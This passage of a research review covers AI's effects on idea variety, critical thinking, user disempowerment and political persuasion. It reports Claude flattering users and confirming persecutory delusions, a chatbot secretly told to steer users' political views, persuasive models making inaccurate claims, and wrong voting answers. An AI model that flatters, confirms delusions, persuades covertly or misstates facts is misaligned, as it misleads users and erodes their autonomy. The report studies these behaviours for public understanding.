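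Some answers matched almost word for word. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave the same motto for a social media page about success. In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues requested a metaphor about time and reported two main clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

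Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the rest were scattered among a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and many other comparisons rather than forming a second cluster. In 43 of the original study's models, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%.

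Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned what a score of 0.8 means. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1, as a reference point, though they now say in their paper that this isn't a matched baseline. Answers to the same request naturally share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even pairs of answers with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. In the original data, about 61% of all pairs did, two to three times the share, so some convergence remains after this correction.

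Neither study shows that the models are less varied than people. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and people might choose that comparison as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests but suspected that AI had written most of them, so they didn't use them. As more people use AI, researchers will find it harder to measure how varied human writing is without it.

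Terwiesch and colleagues do have a human baseline, from students in a product design course. They asked for new products for college students costing less than $50, and measured variety as one minus the average similarity:

| Source of the ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
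| GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, the March 2023 version | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, each idea from a separate session | 0.452 |

All but one of the later models they tested produced more varied ideas than the 2023 version of GPT-4, and the best came close to the students' variety. The exception, OpenAI's o3-mini, repeatedly proposed desk organisers. These models all date from February 2025 or earlier. Schaeffer's set includes models from 2026, and the similarity among each model's own answers was still about 0.8, so the problem has not disappeared in newer models.

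The last row may be the most relevant to society. A chatbot that lists many ideas in a single session can avoid repeating itself. When a hundred people each ask for one idea, neither they nor the chatbot can see the other answers. If they all type the same request, they could get much less variety than one person who asks for a hundred ideas.

### Methods that restore variety

As the table also shows, giving the model a different persona each time, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, brought variety close to the students' level. A random design constraint, such as requiring the product to fold flat into an envelope, helped somewhat less. Asking the model to make its ideas bolder made them more alike, because the model often added a scent. Stranger personas produced ideas less like the students', but those ideas still formed clusters.

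Pooling several companies' models did statistically about as well as the students, but only 0.007 better than the best single model. Someone who already uses a varied model gains little from adding three others, though someone who uses a repetitive one could gain a lot.

Rewording a request can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to work out what most models would say and do something else. Among answers that clearly had one main idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but this increase could be due to chance. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were still good.

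Companies could build such instructions into their products so users wouldn't have to think of them. Whether they should depends on the task. A novelist may want a chatbot to avoid the obvious answer, but a patient asking how to treat a burn does not.

### Speech, science and languages

Some changes are visible outside experiments. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) studied recordings of academic talks on YouTube, and later added podcasts. After ChatGPT's release, speakers began using words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more than earlier trends predicted. Some speakers may have read from scripts that ChatGPT had edited, but the change also appeared in unscripted conversation. This is good evidence that AI can influence how people talk, but we can infer little from it about what they think, since people can use the same words and reach opposite conclusions.

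*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who could have AI analyse their games. The players converged on similar opening moves. Some chess openings are better than others, so players who drop a bad one lose nothing of value, except perhaps some enjoyment. A similar fall in variety would be more worrying where nobody can tell which choice is best.

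Science is a more important case, because it depends on people investigating different things. In a *Nature* study, Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower and led to 22% less engagement between scientists. This is probably because AI works best where there is already a lot of data, so scientists who use it work on the same well-documented problems.

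The individual advantages may be partly due to who uses AI, since ambitious scientists with large laboratories may adopt it sooner. The study found the narrowing by comparing AI-assisted papers with other papers. This doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics, because AI-assisted papers may add to existing research instead of replacing it. Topics would disappear only if scientists or funders moved away from them. The data also go back to 1980 and mostly involve AI other than chatbots, including older kinds of machine learning, so the finding is more about AI as a research tool than about scientists who let AI think for them.

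Uneven language coverage could also reduce variety. The United Nations panel describes AI's inputs and outcomes as linguistically uneven and says AI still lacks strong performance across languages and cultures. It adds that the data needed to cover other languages are concentrated where companies build AI, so most countries can't fully adapt the systems to local needs. A student in Nigeria who gets better answers in English than in Yoruba has a reason to ask in English, and perhaps eventually to write in it. The panel treats cultural and linguistic erasure as a risk to avoid rather than an effect researchers have already measured.

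### How AI can add variety

Comparisons of average similarity don't account for people who write only because they have AI. Suppose 100 people write stories without AI and produce 80 different plots. With AI, 300 people write stories, but only 40% of their plots are different. The stories are more alike on average, yet readers can choose from 120 plots instead of 80. Readers may not benefit if the extra plots are hard to find among the repetitive ones.

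Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied papers on three large preprint sites, where scientists post work before journals review it. Scientists who began using AI to write posted more papers and cited a wider range of earlier work. The increase in papers was especially large among those who were probably not native English speakers. Together with the study by Hao and colleagues, their study suggests that AI can narrow the topics scientists choose while widening the range of people who publish and the sources they use.

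Cheap translation could have a similar effect. A Vietnamese essayist can now reach readers in Brazil without a publisher, and those readers can check how Vietnamese newspapers report a trade dispute. People who can work in their own language also have less reason to give it up. These benefits will be smallest for the languages that AI translates worst. Translation can also remove cultural differences, for example by replacing a local proverb with a familiar English one.

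People can bring variety to AI through what they ask. GPT-4o's product ideas became more varied when it worked on problems that students had noticed in their own lives. Someone who asks for a birthday poem and mentions her father's pigeons will get a poem that few others get. But many people type something short and accept the first answer, so people will get less variety from AI than it could produce. Terwiesch and colleagues also found that AI covered more of the range of students' ideas when it generated more of its own. Going from 100 AI ideas to 1,000 reduced the average distance between a student's idea and the nearest AI idea from 0.55 to 0.48, though the most unusual student idea remained far from any of the AI's.

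### From similarity to harm

None of these studies tested whether a society does worse because its members' texts have become more similar. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) argues that uniform AI output could narrow what a society knows and weaken its ability to innovate, but it doesn't measure either effect.

The product ideas provide a limited test of whether the missing variety was valuable. Terwiesch and colleagues asked potential customers how likely they were to buy each product. Ideas from GPT-4 were seven times as likely as the students' ideas to be among the top 10%, despite being much more alike. The less a student's idea resembled any AI idea, the less customers wanted to buy it. For a company looking for one product to sell next year, the loss of variety was therefore harmless or even helpful. But people and AI produced equal numbers of ideas that were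 both highly novel and attractive to buyers, and customers may not recognise a valuable invention when they first read about it.

These results are hard to apply to public life, where variety matters partly because it helps groups catch mistakes. The similarity of people's writing doesn't show whether they are making the same mistakes. Two citizens may write very different letters while believing the same false claim about a vaccine, and two others may use AI to write almost identical letters after checking the facts independently. To find out whether AI is causing correlated error, researchers would have to record how often people are wrong about the same questions.

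## Usage records and surveys

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the task and decided who could use AI. In everyday life, people choose what to use AI for, and chatbot companies keep records of what users type. Those records rarely show why someone asked or what they did next, so researchers also survey users.

### What people ask ChatGPT to do

Aaron Chatterji, David Deming and colleagues (2025) analysed a random sample of messages that people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent between May 2024 and June 2025. An AI model sorted the messages so the researchers didn't have to read private conversations. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 49% of messages were "asking", or seeking information and advice. Another 40% were "doing", or requesting output such as an email or code. In the remaining 11%, people were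 "expressing" thoughts or feelings without wanting anything done. Among messages about work, 56% were "doing".

Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total, according to researchers quoted by the website Silicon Canals. This matters because nobody requires people to keep up their skills outside work, the way airlines require pilots to keep up theirs.

The categories are a poor guide to how much thinking people delegate. "Asking" covers both a request for the boiling point of ethanol, which delegates almost no thinking, and a woman's question about whether to leave her husband, which may delegate a great deal. "Doing" covers both reformatting a list and writing a school essay. About one message in ten involves tutoring, but that figure doesn't separate pupils who want an explanation from pupils who want the answer.

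The records on writing are somewhat reassuring. United Nations University reports that two-thirds of writing requests involve editing, critiquing or translating text that the user supplied, and people who bring their own draft have already done some of the thinking. But the text may be someone else's, and the experiments on writing assistants found that AI can shift the opinion a writer seems to hold.

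Newer studies suggest that the mix depends on who is using the chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate paper on India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that the share of doing, or requests for finished work, rose steadily with age, though young people may delegate schoolwork. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) put self-expression at 16.7% of Australian conversations, compared with 7.5% in OpenAI's global figures. This difference may be due to the sample. The Australian conversations come from WildChat, whose users agreed to share what they typed in return for free access and may use a chatbot differently from ordinary customers.

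### Conversations that could distort beliefs, values or actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025 to find those that could weaken people's control over their own lives. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person "disempowered" in a situation if her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could leave her beliefs accurate but pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife. Or, if she is short of time and asks it to write her public comment, it could write one that doesn't reflect her position.

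This definition covers authenticity and accurate belief much better than competence. Sharma and colleagues say that losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't disempower someone who has GPS. They also don't count deference as harmful in itself, since people can sensibly defer to a doctor.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller AI model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each of the three categories. Opus mainly rated the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows a person's real values. It also checked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who came back to say she regretted sending a message.

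| What the AI could distort | What counted as severe | Most common form in moderate and severe cases | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | Flattering agreement with what the user believes | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | Verdicts on someone's character | None found |
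| Actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the AI | Complete scripts for the user to send or follow | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential in each of the other two categories was rarer, but appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

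Problems most often began with a suspicion or hope that the user brought, rather than something Claude invented. Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on its agreement. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote out full romantic messages and told users how long to wait before sending them. Users rarely objected, and most had asked for the verdict or script.

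These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than a precise count. They report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating.

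### Why a low rate can still mean many people

Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Other chatbots may have higher or lower rates, because they answer differently and attract different users.

A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are at risk. If each conversation had an independent 0.076% chance of being severe, someone who had ten a week would have about a 33% chance of at least one severe conversation in a year. But the risk is probably concentrated in fewer people. A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him might have fifty severe conversations while most users have none. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the severe ones came from many people once each or from a few people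 repeatedly.

The people most at risk of being disempowered by AI may also be the least able to cope with bad advice. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of abuse or a mental health crisis. The more vulnerable users seemed, the more often Claude's answers had the potential to disempower them.

### Users liked these conversations

Claude users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that, in all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

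Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, but above average when a user had adopted a false belief. This is probably because someone whose message starts a quarrel soon finds out, while someone who wrongly believes that a colleague is plotting against him may feel grateful for the warning. A company that trained its models only to earn high ratings could therefore make false beliefs more common among users.

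The ratings don't prove that people prefer to have their judgement replaced. Users rated whole conversations and never saw an alternative answer. They may have liked Claude's patience or speed, and might have been just as happy with a reply that asked what they thought.

In the same data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This was partly because people discussed risky subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Claude may have become more agreeable, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Or, as models made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations made up more of the sample.

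### What records cannot show

Anthropic has acknowledged that its earlier usage research showed a great deal about what people use Claude for, but far less about how it affects them. The main gap is that usage records don't show what people would have done without the chatbot. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a message breaking up with his girlfriend. Without it, he might have spent a week working out what he wanted to say, asked his sister to write it, or stopped answering his girlfriend's calls. Only in the first case has the chatbot replaced his own thinking, and in the last it may have made him behave better.

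Usage records usually end with the chatbot's answer and don't show what the user does with it. Someone who asks for a draft message might send it unchanged or rewrite every line, and a student who copies an explanation leaves the same record as one who checks it in two textbooks. The records also can't show whether anyone's abilities have changed, because a chatbot company sees almost nothing of what its users can do without AI.

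### Surveys of critical thinking

Several researchers have asked people whether AI affects how carefully they think. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people such as analysts and teachers who work mainly with information. All used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks they had done with it and said they had thought critically in about 60% of them. They were less likely to report thinking critically when they were confident that the AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident that they could do it themselves.

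Michael Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that those who used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores. The correlation was −0.68, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. James (2026) notes in *A 2025 study of over 600 people found a correlation* that the gap was widest among young people.

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about how much they trusted and used AI in their courses. It also asked about three habits: reflecting on their own understanding, questioning evidence, and wanting to know why something works. A student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection than a student with average use, 0.41 lower on questioning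 evidence, and 0.21 lower on wanting to know why something works.

Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more, and so were more prone to these lower scores. Neither long experience with AI nor more years at university protected them. If AI use causes the lower scores, teaching students to be comfortable with it won't be enough to prevent them.

### Why these surveys cannot settle the direction

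Choudhuri and colleagues propose a "cognitive debt cycle", in which AI use weakens students' intellectual habits and weaker habits make them rely on AI more. They assumed in their statistical model that AI use affects reflection, but they chose that direction on theoretical grounds, and a single survey can't test it. They acknowledge that they found associations and not causes, so the association may arise because students who dislike puzzling things out use AI more.

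A third factor could also explain part of the other two results. The workers in Lee's study may have trusted AI most with easy tasks, such as shortening an email, that need little critical thought with or without AI. In Gerlich's survey, younger people used AI more and scored lower, and many of them had not finished their education.

Another problem is that self-ratings don't measure how well people think. An accountant who used to check 50 invoices a day might now let AI clear 45 of them while she studies the five strangest. She could truthfully report doing less critical thinking, yet catch more fraud. Her colleague might call himself a careful thinker because he reads every AI summary to the end, but never notice that one contradicts its source. In the puzzle experiments, people with AI became much more confident even though half its answers were wrong. Surveys will miss some of the harm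 if AI use similarly makes people overrate their thinking, and will exaggerate it if AI use makes them feel guilty.

Using one questionnaire for both measures can also inflate a correlation. A student who feels ashamed of her habits when she answers may report more AI use and less reflection than she would on another day. Choudhuri and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of a serious problem, but the standard checks they used can miss it. Gerlich's questionnaire also relied heavily on people's descriptions of their own habits, which is one reason to doubt that the true relationship is as strong as −0.68. These surveys are evidence that people who use AI heavily often describe themselves as thinking less. That is a good reason to test people without AI, but the surveys can't replace those tests.

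### Learning benefits and the fear of atrophy

In December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears, and Claude classified the answers for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. About 33% of people mentioned benefits for learning, and 91% of that group said they had experienced them in some way. Another concern, cognitive atrophy, meaning that people lose skills or stop thinking for themselves, was mentioned by 17%. Just under half of them (46%, or about 8% of all interviewees) said they had seen it first-hand, in themselves or in others.

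The same person often mentioned both. A lawyer in Israel who saved time by using AI to review contracts asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" Teachers were among those who reported atrophy most often, at 24%, presumably because they saw it in their students. Tradespeople reported it least, at 4%, and 45% said AI had helped them learn. Anthropic suggests that AI may help most when people choose to learn something, while students who have to complete an assignment have more reason to take shortcuts. Most of the experiments on learning used assigned tasks, so they may understate what curious adults gain.

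The two-to-one ratio of benefits to fears doesn't show that the benefits are twice as large. The interviewees were active users of the product, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their worries. People also notice learning more easily than atrophy. Someone who builds her first website knows she has learned something, but she may not discover that her writing has got worse until she has to write without help.

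### Public opinion

The general public is more worried. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May poll by Elon University in which 55% of US adults said they were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, and 15% were confident. Among chatbot users, 39% said they were becoming overly dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves, 51% said that using chatbots made them feel lazy, or as if they were cutting corners, at least sometimes, and 22% had felt manipulated. Most people nevertheless had generally positive reactions to using AI.

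*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found a similar split between personal and social expectations. 16% thought AI would be good for society over the next 20 years, and 40% thought it would be bad. Asked about themselves, 23% expected a good effect and 31% a bad one. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 58% of chatbot users said chatbots helped them to be informed, and 10% said chatbots hurt in this respect. The figures for creativity were closer, at 43% and 22%.

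Americans who worried about dependence on AI reported depending on it less. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans from late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 56% worried about AI leaving people unable to think for themselves. About a fifth of this group said that losing AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. The worry was also less common among people who used AI at work every day (46%) than among those who never did (62%). Heavy users may have learned from experience that the fear is exaggerated, or worried people may avoid AI. Reliance may also come to feel normal, in which case the people most affected would be the least likely to report a problem.

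### What experts expect

Anderson and Rainie canvassed 386 experts in a study that Elon University ran between December 2025 and February 2026. Their first question was whether, and how soon, AI would play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* reports that 82% expected this within ten years.

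People sometimes cite the 82% as a measure of alarm, but an expert who thinks AI will cure diseases and teach children could have given the same answer. Other questions came closer to the concern:

- How much of life will AI influence, guide or control by then? For 56%, the answer was most or nearly all human activities and decisions.
- How resilient will most people be in adjusting? While 53% said somewhat or very resilient, 45% said only a little or not at all.
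- How satisfied will most people be with AI's influence? Here 31% expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32% expected the reverse, and 33% expected equal amounts of each.

The experts therefore agreed far more about AI's growing role than about whether people would cope with it. In response to an open question, they could then write an essay about which capacities people should cultivate and what new vulnerabilities might arise. This wording encourages people to describe dangers and remedies, so the number of essays about lost agency doesn't measure how likely that loss is.

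The Imagining the Digital Future Center calls the exercise a "non-scientific canvassing" of a non-random sample. It invited more than 4,000 people, who could pass the link on to others, but fewer than one in ten took part. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The percentages describe the roughly 330 to 360 people who answered each question, not experts in general. The essays are more useful as a list of possible problems for researchers to investigate.

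### Comparing records with surveys

In both usage records and surveys, people mostly like what they get from AI. Claude users gave good ratings even to conversations that worried the researchers, and chatbot users told Pew that they were better informed. But satisfaction is weak evidence that AI helped them think, since the Turkish pupils who learned less with a plain chatbot also misjudged how much they had learned.

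The Claude records and the Elon poll also suggest that people often choose to delegate. In the records, people asked for verdicts and scripts, and about half the chatbot users in the poll said they were sometimes being lazy or taking easy shortcuts. Telling people they are delegating may achieve little, because many already know.

The biggest disagreement is over how common dependence is. In the Elon poll, 39% of users said they were becoming overly dependent, while Sharma and colleagues based their analysis of reliance on 3,850 conversations, out of 1.5 million, that the model had rated moderate or severe. Much of the gap comes from what each counted. The model rated a conversation moderate only if the user had trouble functioning without AI. A woman who no longer drafts her own emails might tell a pollster that she is too dependent, even though each of her requests for an email looks ordinary.

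Records and surveys also point to different areas of danger. Surveys mostly cover thinking, learning and work, whereas the Claude study found the highest rates in conversations about relationships. It was unlikely to find high rates in programming, because its first filter removed purely technical conversations and its definition excluded most loss of skills. A low rate among programmers therefore doesn't mean they are keeping their skills.

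Surveys, by contrast, miss effects of AI that people don't notice in themselves. Most Claude users who had adopted a false belief kept believing it, so they would have had no reason to tell a pollster that AI had misled them.

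## Evidence on public knowledge and self-government

A man who wrongly believes a colleague is plotting against him mostly harms the two of them, but if a million voters believe a false claim about a tax, everyone has to live with the result, including people who never use AI. Yet a voter who asks a chatbot about her government can't see who influenced the answer.

### Who shapes the answers

A chatbot's maker influences its answers through training and instructions, but so does everyone who wrote the text it learned from, and in some countries the government controls much of that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested whether this control affects what chatbots say. They asked four OpenAI and Anthropic models political questions about 37 countries, in English and in each country's own language. At least 70% of each language's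 speakers lived in one country, so that country's media had probably supplied much of the text in the language. An AI model judged which of the two answers was more favourable to the country's government and institutions. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one.

This is a correlation, and people may write more warmly about their country in their own language. Waight and colleagues therefore looked for the mechanism in China, where they could identify news articles that the state had scripted or selected. In a public collection of Chinese web text used to train AI, they found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with these articles. These made up 1.6% of the collection, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions,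 the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company couldn't remove most of this material by excluding those sites.

The researchers then gave a small open model extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a smaller effect in the same direction. The experiment shows that state media can slant a model, but not how much of the slant in commercial models comes from state media, because companies don't disclose what they train on.

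Chatbots that search the web can also pass on state media directly. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined 2,961 citations in 16 countries and found that AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic. The gap arises because commercial outlets got only 61% of the citations their traffic would predict, while state outlets got about as many as predicted. This is perhaps because many commercial publishers charge readers or block AI companies' software.

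Models also differ according to who made them. Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2024) asked popular models to describe thousands of political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Models from different regions described the same people more or less favourably, and so did models from different American companies. The researchers could not tell which of these differences the companies had intended. A company can create a slant unintentionally through its choice of training data or of the people who rate its model's answers.

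Elon Musk's company xAI provides a clearer case of deliberate change. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, told a user that misinformation was among the biggest threats to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next version named low birth rates instead. Stuart Thompson and colleagues at The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok on a set of political questions. They found that by 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third.

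Two months earlier, Grok had started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without permission. Users noticed quickly because the claims were out of place and Grok answers many questions publicly on the social network X. A subtler change to answers that people read in private could go unnoticed for much longer.

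### How far a conversation moves opinion

Control over the answers matters politically only if the answers change what people think or do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about political statements covering 707 issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. Among participants contacted a month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

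Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%. The most successful method generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. It raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly equal to that of a much larger version of GPT-4o, so a group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence increased the effect by 27%, from 8.3 to 10.6 points, compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving the model personal information about the user added less than a point, which somewhat eases the fear that AI will win elections by tailoring its arguments to each voter.

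The models that made the most factual claims also tended to be less accurate. About 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 16 points and make 22 factual claims per conversation. About 30% of those claims, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

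Hause Lin and colleagues ran a second set of experiments, on real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who opposed the model's candidate, and larger when the model argued about policy instead of personality. In all three countries Lin's team studied, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-wing ones.

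The other two countries were Canada and Poland, which held national elections in 2025. The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that the models shifted opponents' views there by up to 10 points, and that about one respondent in ten changed their answer when asked how they would vote that day. Americans may have been harder to move because most already had firm opinions about Trump. A shift on the scale also doesn't always change a vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will still vote for his opponent.

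Part of AI's persuasive power comes from how fast it can write. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A rule limiting the length of automated political messages might remove much of AI's advantage, although a campaign could still run thousands of conversations at once.

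AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to add their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the larger of two experiments, talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a campaign might gain more by using AI to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents.

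### From a paid conversation to an election

All these participants were paid to talk about politics, so the studies may exaggerate the danger. A campaign has to get voters' attention first, and voters can close the window, change the subject or hear the other side's reply an hour later. But participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence: Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025). That could have put them on their guard, in which case the experiments may understate the danger in this respect.

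Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions much closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters in three US states used for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject, like those in the earlier experiments.

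| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden effect on overall opinion was barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point change in support could easily have been chance.

The main obstacle was that people seldom raised topics that let the chatbot bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. Those who did encounter it changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. They also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot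 biased and less willing to keep using it, which would lose a company customers.

This is the best evidence so far on what a company could do by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions, and it suggests that this danger is smaller than the paid studies indicate. It doesn't rule out larger effects from a model trained to persuade, or from a chatbot that relies on slanted sources across many subjects. The participants were also paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and they knew they were in a study. A 1-point shift would matter in a close election if it were real, but it would have to last despite everything else voters hear.

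Campaigns could also use AI openly, for example by having it text voters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that AI could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But the paper concludes that AI chatbots probably weren't yet a substantial threat to democracy, because it is hard to get enough voters to talk to them, and that the risk would grow as more people used them.

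### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

That problem goes away when voters ask a chatbot about an election. In an AP-NORC poll published before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. But in a March survey, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% said they would be uncomfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

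Voters can use AI to help choose a candidate and still make the decision themselves. David Rand, a Cornell professor who worked on both of the large 2025 studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) how he had prepared for a school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum, asked the AI which candidates best matched his values, and then checked his choices with friends who knew more about local politics. Without AI, he might have skipped the video and voted with less information. But Rand warned that AI tends to describe candidates in terms of the user's own biases, and not every voter has well-informed friends to ask.

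A wrong answer about how to vote can do more harm than a slanted one about a candidate, because it can stop someone from voting. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the public website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

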